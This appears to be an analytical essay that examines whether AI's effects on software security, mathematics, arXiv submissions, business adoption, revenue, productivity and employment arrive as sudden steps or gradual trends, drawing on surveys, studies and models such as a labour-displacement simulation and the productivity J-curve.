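Repairs lagged far behind discovery. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some reports may have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without the ledger showing it, but those explanations would have to cover thousands of cases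 to close the gap.

Microsoft responded much faster. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had fixed in any previous full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft controls its own code and employs people to repair it, whereas Anthropic's reports went to many separate maintainers, each of whom had to understand a flaw, write a fix and make sure it broke nothing else.

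The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, but the danger can still grow as people find more flaws. At that rate, 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers exploit, compared with fewer than 700 among the flaws recorded in 2025. The figure for 2026 could also rise as attackers start using the newer flaws.

### Hundreds of mathematical results in one day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated results on hundreds of open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which the AI fully solved 63% and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the AI about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9%. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues estimate cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Most results came from a single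 prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

Mathematicians can take months or years to check a difficult proof. But 42% of these results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and this removed much of the usual delay. People still had to check the other results in the ordinary way. They also had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem, and four days later nobody had done so. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

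Computers can also confirm a proof before anyone understands it. In November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, after about six weeks of work. Members of the Lean community soon confirmed the proof, some 17 million lines of Lean, by computer, but mathematicians did not yet understand how it worked, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Anyone who wants to use its ideas on another problem has to wait until mathematicians understand it.

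The security surge and the mathematical one both came mainly from stronger models, not from a new product that let people use an older model's existing abilities. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an internal frontier model. OpenAI used the model itself and gave mathematicians the finished papers, so universities didn't have to adopt anything before the results could appear. The company also chose the release date. If it had posted each result when the model found it, the same work would have looked more like a steep slope than a jump.

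Young mathematicians had begun to reconsider their careers before the October release. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) planned a small survey of their own department, but it spread to nearly 60 universities and drew 268 anonymous answers from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. DeepTech reports that nearly 70% had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI was draining their motivation. Over half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it. Even so, about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for ChatGPT's top plan. DeepTech suggests they did so largely for fear of falling behind in publishing.

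Almost all of the survey's respondents had answered before 6 October, according to Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff's *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). They were reacting to earlier progress, so the survey can't show how the October results affected them. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to reply. The question, reproduced in Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026), asked about the probability of continuing in academic mathematics. Like Chegg's investors, the respondents had changed their forecasts, and it could take years to see how many actually leave.

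### Rules that take effect on a date

AI also put pressure on arXiv, the free website where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before journals review them. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's September submissions for three years.

| September | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
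| 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

This is a large change in slope, though three figures are too few to show when it began or whether there was also a step. arXiv's rules changed more abruptly. CERN Courier (2026) reported that by July 2026, authors who submitted unchecked AI output risked a year's suspension. arXiv's volunteer moderators had restricted only people who submitted far more than usual until 1 October, when arXiv announced a limit of two submissions a month for everyone in every field, effective the same day.

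Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, so submissions per day rose only about 1%, whereas growth of 40% a year is nearly 3% a month. The cap may have slowed submissions a little, but one month is too short to tell. Most researchers presumably write fewer than two papers a month anyway. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to avoid it by having different co-authors submit.

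Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" that gives arXiv time to improve its moderation. The September papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five submissions. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits the science it publishes to what its volunteers have time to handle. In the weak-link formula, arXiv had too little human work, H, for the growing supply of papers, X. It could restrict X immediately, but increasing H will take longer.

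Regulators can act suddenly, as Italy's did when it halted ChatGPT in 2023. A single authority can ban a product in a day, but adoption is slower because thousands of organisations have to learn to use it.

A restriction can also let ability build up unused, as a missing product does. If a health ministry bans an AI tool for five years and then approves it, every hospital can start on the same date. Hospitals that prepared during the ban could switch at once, as AT&T's exchanges did, and the total across hospitals might jump. Hospitals that began preparing only after approval would switch at different times. Institutions therefore smooth the curve when they decide separately, but a common rule or deadline can make it steeper.

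### Why speed matters even if the total does not change

The speed of automation may affect workers even if AI eventually automates the same amount of work. In *Too fast to adjust*, the economist Levy Yeyati (2026) models an economy that eventually automates 35% of its work and has already completed a tenth of that change. Individual firms may switch abruptly, but total adoption follows a smooth S-shaped curve. He compares a slow transition with one that takes 70% less time.

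| | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time for adoption to go from 10% to 90% of its final level | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Most workers displaced in a year, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Most workers who can retrain and find new work in a year, as a share of the workforce | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Share of displaced workers who persistently leave the labour force | 8% | 26% |

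Both versions displace the same number of workers, 31.5% of the workforce. In the faster one, workers lose their jobs up to three times as fast as the retraining system can help them, so a long queue builds up. Those who find new work enter their new sector at about the same time, which temporarily lowers wages there. Waiting becomes less worthwhile, so more people give up and go on disability benefits or retire. The share of the whole workforce that leaves rises from about 2.5% to about 8.2%.

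The 26% is a result of the model, but the 8% is an input that Levy Yeyati chose to match a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers. He also assumed the retraining capacity, because nobody has measured it. With half as much capacity, the share who leave rises from 24.4% in the slower version to 45.3% in the faster one. So the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that, at the assumed capacity, the extra speed would improve total welfare only if automation eventually raised labour productivity by at least 7.2%. This calculation values a year outside the labour force at 58% of the earnings the worker gives up. His two scenarios, based on OECD estimates, have gains of about 4.1% and 9.4%, so the extra speed could either reduce or improve welfare. If AI eventually automates only 25% of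 work, the required gain falls to 3.8%.

Individual firms have little reason to avoid the busiest years. At the peak of the slower transition, each additional displaced worker lengthens the queue and costs the other people in it the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. For a worker displaced five years later, the cost is 0.46 years. The firm that automates the job doesn't pay this cost, so it may automate at the peak even when waiting would be better overall.

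The history of telephone exchanges partly supports the model. Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the labour market after AT&T automated a city's exchanges were as likely to have jobs as before, because secretarial work, food service and other occupations grew. But ten years later, the existing operators were less likely to be working than similar women elsewhere, and those who had jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. In cities where the Great Depression had weakened demand, the loss of operators' jobs seems to have outweighed the growth in other work. This fits Levy Yeyati's argument that the damage depends on how many people the rest of the economy can absorb. But operators were only about 2% of working women, and AT&T replaced them over several decades, so their experience can't show what would happen if almost a third of all workers had to move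 to other work within a few years.

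## What national adoption, productivity and employment figures show

US national figures for 2026 look nothing like Levy Yeyati's faster transition. Americans use AI much more than they did two years ago, and growth has recently sped up in some series, but neither productivity nor employment shows a step after a product release. The largest jump in the official adoption figures came from a change in the wording of a survey question.

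### Firms that say they use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sixth of a panel of 1.2 million businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% did by late 2025. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a jump to 17.3% in the survey covering 3 to 16 November 2025.

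The Bureau had changed its question in between, from asking about the use of AI "in producing goods or services" to asking about its use in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements would have answered no before the change and yes after it.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses the old question had missed rather than to a surge in adoption. European surveys ask about both kinds of use, and on average five times as many firms report using AI for any purpose as report using it in production. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) calculates that use under the old question grew by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, growth in the six weeks between the last old survey and the first new one would account for only about half a point of the seven-point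 jump.

In October 2026 the Bureau changed the wording again, this time because of an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI, as Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new name made little difference to the share saying yes, which was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, 24.2% in the next, and 25.0% in the one after that, which covers the two weeks to 1 November.

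Within each version of the question, growth seems to have sped up. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two joined lines to the old series and finds that the slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around late August 2024. He let the data choose the date, so he treats the break as exploratory. In the newer series, a straight line through the first twelve surveys, from November 2025 to mid-April 2026, rises by about 6 points a year, and a line through the other twelve, up to early October, rises by about 11. This acceleration is probably real, but the surveys are too noisy to date it to a month, let alone to a product launch. It was also hard to see at the time. In May, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) still reported that overall use "hovered between 17% and 20%".

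Noise has also misled people into thinking AI use was falling. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart showing a decline among large companies. In Willison's version of the chart, the share of firms with at least 250 employees using AI fell from about 14% to 12% within a couple of months. Under the broader question, the share of these firms using AI rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October.

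The Census figure counts a shop with two employees and a chain with 100,000 as one firm each. Companies with at least 250 employees make up under 1% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers Allen counts, so estimates weighted by employment are much higher. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. Allen also reports a November 2025 survey of executives in which 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI. That is an upper limit on how many people have access to AI at work, and is only weak evidence of how many use it.

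The closest thing to a step in national adoption appears in spending records from Ramp, a corporate card provider. The share of its customers paying for an AI product jumped in the months after ChatGPT's launch and has risen steadily since, to more than half in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Both sides expect this kind of jump in sign-ups. Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI built into other software, and it counts a firm that buys one subscription the same as one that has reorganised around AI.

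### What workers report

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64 about their own use of generative AI. The table shows their results alongside some of the releases from earlier sections. The figures up to spring 2026 come from their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The last row comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

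| Quarter | Workers using it for their job | Adults using it for any purpose | Selected releases in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 33.3% | 44.6% | First reasoning model in ChatGPT |
| Q4 2024 | 31.0% | 46.3% | |
| Q1 2025 | 32.7% | 48.0% | Claude Code |
| Q2 2025 | 35.1% | 51.9% | Codex, Claude Opus 4 |
| Q3 2025 | 37.4% | 54.5% | GPT-5 |
| Q4 2025 | 40.7% | 55.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
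| Q1 2026 | 43.4% | 57.9% | Cowork |
| Q2 2026 | 45.2% | 61.8% | |
| Q3 2026 | 40.5% | 60.8% | Claude Opus 5 |

From the end of 2024 to spring 2026, the share of workers using AI at work rose from 31% to 45%, growing by between 1.7 and 3.4 percentage points every quarter, with no distinct jump after any release. The gradual view predicts this smooth growth, although the rise is fast for any technology.

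The fall of almost five points in August 2026 is odd. The surveys average about 4,500 people each, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a change. Summer holidays are a poor explanation because use rose in August 2025. Some workers may have stopped using AI, or the sample may have differed in a way the weighting did not correct. One survey isn't enough to tell which, and the next could easily reverse the fall.

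The share of work hours spent using generative AI also fell. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported a share of 6.3% for May 2026, and the August figure was 5.3%, or about two hours in a 40-hour week averaged over all workers. Two years earlier the estimate was between 0.5% and 3.5%, so intensity of use has clearly grown, but without a visible jump.

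Workers estimated in August that AI saved time equal to 2.1% of all work hours, or about 50 minutes a week. If they turned all of it into extra output, output per hour would be about 2% higher than without AI. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's launch, that is a little over half a percentage point a year. The real effect could be smaller, because people may spend the time on something else, and they can badly misjudge how much time they save, as METR's programmers did.

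*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls current adoption "widespread but shallow". People use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. People with nearly the same job and access to the same products therefore make different choices, and a missing product can't explain the difference.

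### Usage data from Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies' records show what people do with AI, which national surveys mostly miss. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) classified samples of conversations with Claude. Anthropic added web search to Claude in March 2025 and a Research mode in April. Between early 2025 and August, the share of conversations about searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%, and the share about internet-based research rose from 0.003% to 0.27%. Appel and colleagues think such features enabled new kinds of work rather than only speeding up existing uses.

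This is reasonable evidence that new products let people use abilities models already have, since a model with no web connection can't search the web however capable it is. But the two tasks together made up less than 1% of conversations. Anthropic also released a better model between samples, and the samples are too far apart in time to show whether the change was sudden.

The share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task also rose, from 27% to 39% in eight months. Better models, users' growing confidence or a change in who was using Claude could explain this. Part of the rise came from using a newer model to classify the conversations, but a large increase remained when Appel and colleagues reran the analysis with the older model.

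They also found signs of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software need to give it the right background information for complex jobs, and some may first have to spend heavily to modernise their data.

OpenAI's figures show that total ChatGPT use is a poor guide to how much people use it for work. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that daily messages from consumer accounts rose nearly sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%, so work messages grew a little more than threefold. The data exclude business accounts, where the share of work messages is presumably much higher.

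### Revenue on a logarithmic scale

OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart. It was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, its finance chief Sarah Friar wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. If OpenAI's had kept tripling each year, it would have reached about $46 billion at the end of September 2026 and $55 billion at the end of November.

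The November figure was about $50 billion and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Revenue was therefore slightly above the line in September and slightly below it in November. It would normally have grown by a fifth in that time, so the plateau is noticeable, but two months is too short to establish a downward kink. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times the figure for a year earlier.

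An accounting choice could have created a much larger false step. In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) says that figure had been adjusted upwards to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes on $80, the AI company can report either amount. A chart that put the $70 billion next to earlier figures calculated the other way would show a jump in September and a crash in October, though neither would reflect a change in what customers paid.

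Anthropic's revenue growth accelerated in early 2026. According to *Anthropic raises $13B Series F at $183B post-money valuation* (2025), annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Growth then slowed, and revenue reached about $9 billion at the end of the year. By early April 2026 it had passed $30 billion, the company said when announcing an expanded partnership with Google and Broadcom. It had doubled about every two months since December.

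Ramp's records also show Anthropic gaining business customers much faster from early 2026, until more firms paid for its products than for those of any other company in the index. This looks much like the lag and abrupt rise in Aschenbrenner's footnote. But Claude Code had been on sale for a year by then, and the faster growth followed both a better model, Opus 4.5, and a new product, Cowork. The growth therefore doesn't show how much existing but unused model ability a product made usable.

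A company can also grow at its rivals' expense. The share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI levelled off late in 2025, while the share paying for any AI kept rising steadily. The kink in Anthropic's growth is specific to one supplier and largely disappears in the total number of firms that pay for AI. Even total AI revenue would measure spending rather than benefit, since firms may pay for months while they find out whether a tool helps.

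### Why share prices jump first

Sudden steps are easiest to find in share prices, but share prices are among the worst measures of AI's effect on output because they depend on the profits investors expect, with distant profits counting for less. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, point out that investors often pay for future productivity gains before any appear in companies' cash flows.

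Suppose investors expect a company to earn $1 billion a year forever and want a return of 8%. The company is worth $12.5 billion. After a product launch, they expect profits to be 50% higher, but only after five more years. The company's value jumps by 34% in a day, to about $16.8 billion, while its profits, staff and output stay the same for five years. If investors change their minds during those years, the price falls back without any change in output for the national accounts to record.

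The price can also jump without any news about AI. If investors start accepting a return of 7%, the original company is worth $14.3 billion, or 14% more, with the same expected profits. Share prices also reflect only the profits that go to a company's owners. A chatbot that halves the price of translation might raise the output of thousands of customers but ruin the shareholders of a translation agency, much as Chegg lost almost half its market value in a day.

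Wang and Chen judge that AI is a real technological revolution, but that parts of the market are in a bubble. Chip makers have large revenues to support their valuations, while some start-ups' valuations depend mostly on gains far in the future. A high price doesn't show which investors are right, because nobody can observe what profits it was reasonable to expect.

### Productivity and the J-curve

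American output per hour outside farming grew by about 1.2% in the third quarter of 2026, the latest available. That is an annualised rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to the revised estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December.

Productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, with about half of the rise in the third quarter itself. The annual figure is almost the same as the average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, so the third-quarter rise doesn't show that an AI step has arrived. Growth since 2019 has been faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, which might be a kink in the trend, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Its average is also barely above the 2.2% a year since 1947.

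The Bureau of Labor Statistics is also still revising the figures. On 5 November it first estimated productivity growth at 3.6% for the quarter, as Newsroom America reported, and at 2.1% over the year, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. The revision to the quarterly figure alone amounted to 0.3% of output per hour, about half of what AI might add in a year if workers' reported time savings are right and they use them fully.

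Spending on data centres can raise measured output before any customer gets more done with AI, because construction and equipment count as output when companies build or install them. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that implies about $765 billion of AI-related capital spending in 2026.

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that an important new technology may make productivity look worse at first. Firms have to invest in new processes, training and organisation before they can get much from the technology. The national accounts record most of the wages firms pay for this work but little of what it creates. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when the investment pays off and firms spend less time on it.

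A hypothetical firm illustrates the steps. It starts with productivity of 100 and moves some staff from making products to reorganising the business around AI. In the last column, an hour of reorganisation has the same value as an hour of production.

| Year | Staff time spent reorganising | Measured productivity | Productivity with reorganisation counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
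| 1 | 6% | 94 | 100 |
| 2 | 6% | 98 | 104 |
| 3 | 3% | 107 | 110 |
| 4 | 0% | 115 | 115 |

In year 1 the firm pays everyone but makes 6% fewer products, so it appears less productive. From year 1 to year 4, measured productivity rises by 22%, although the real improvement is 15%. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

In the older case of computers, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting hidden investment in hardware and software would raise total factor productivity, which compares output with both capital and labour, to 15.9% above its official level at the end of 2017. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran and colleagues (2025) found a J-curve among American manufacturers that adopted AI for industrial uses. Their factories became less productive in the short run, but early adopters that survived grew faster later.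 The data end in 2021 and mostly concern machinery, not chatbots.

The theory predicts that each adopting firm will see a small dip after a product release, then a rise over the following years. The national curve would be even smoother, because one firm's dip coincides with another's gains. A step would appear only if reorganisation took almost no time, as Aschenbrenner expects with a drop-in worker.

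The American figures show no visible dip, but the theory could still be right. If firms moved 1% of all working time into reorganisation over a year, growth might fall from 2.3% to 1.3% that year. A fall of that size is within the ordinary range, and something else could easily offset it. The theory is therefore hard to refute with national data, but researchers can test it by following individual firms. Those that reorganise most should lose output first and gain more afterwards.

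Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 90% reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three, which is under half a percentage point a year. Their forecast may be wrong, but executives would have to buy any drop-in worker, and they did not expect a sudden jump in productivity.

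### Employment

Total employment shows no step either. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms whether AI had changed their number of employees in the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease. Tabarrok reports that two years later, when far more firms were using AI, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, with more than 95% seeing no change. These percentages count firms, not jobs, so a few giant companies could cut many workers without affecting them, although Tabarrok notes that answers were similar across firm sizes. A manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may also not think of it as an effect of AI.

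The strongest evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used monthly records from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of American workers. It compared people of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI, and allowed for shocks that affected a whole firm. By mid-2025, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to those in the least exposed. Older workers in the most exposed occupations did not see the same decline.

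*AI and Jobs* describes the 13% as a cut in junior hiring at companies that adopted AI, but the payroll study compares occupations and doesn't observe which firms use AI. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) looked at adoption more directly in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They searched job advertisements for firms recruiting people to integrate generative AI, and used CVs to track employment at those firms. From early 2023, junior employment there fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more.

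Both studies find a gap that widens over time, which is a kink, but the cause is disputed. The decline began around the end of 2022, when few companies could have reorganised around a chatbot that had only just come out. Interest rates were also rising, and technology firms were ending a hiring boom. Controlling for firm-wide shocks accounts for some of these effects, but not for any that hit programmers harder than other staff at the same company. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also differ from other firms in other ways that reduce junior hiring.

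*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of disruption in the economy as a whole. Since ChatGPT's launch, the mix of American occupations had changed only slightly faster than it did when the internet was spreading, and the faster change had begun before the launch. This measure would detect a broad upheaval but could miss a fall in hiring of people in their early twenties, who are a small part of the workforce.

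Danish records give more precise results. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to government registers of earnings and hours. They compared changes over time between chatbot users and non-users, and between workers whose employers did and did not encourage chatbot use. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out changes larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but this led to little increase in their pay.

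The Danish and American results conflict less than the 13% and 1% figures make it seem. The Danish figures mostly cover people who already had jobs, while the American decline comes largely from firms hiring fewer young people. The Danish surveys also came before coding agents. They are good evidence that giving workers a chatbot caused no sudden change in pay or hours, but they don't measure the effects of later products.

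The largest estimate of jobs not created comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. In November 2026 they calculated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to employers not hiring people rather than laying them off, and suggests AI as a possible cause.

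The 700,000 figure is a fall in recorded employment, but the 1.5 million figure also depends on the trend used for comparison. If white-collar employment was on trend in April 2023, more than half the gap is growth that the trend predicted but that did not occur. Assuming slower growth after the pandemic would make the gap smaller. The recorded fall averages under 20,000 jobs a month and began long before capable agents, so it looks like a change in slope rather than a sudden step.

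Employment of software engineers has kept growing, but more slowly than it would have without AI, which fits the report's explanation. Higher interest rates or a correction after pandemic hiring could produce the same pattern across white-collar work. If AI is the main cause, hiring should have fallen most in the occupations where workers use AI most, and the gap between those occupations and others should have widened faster after agents improved in late 2025.
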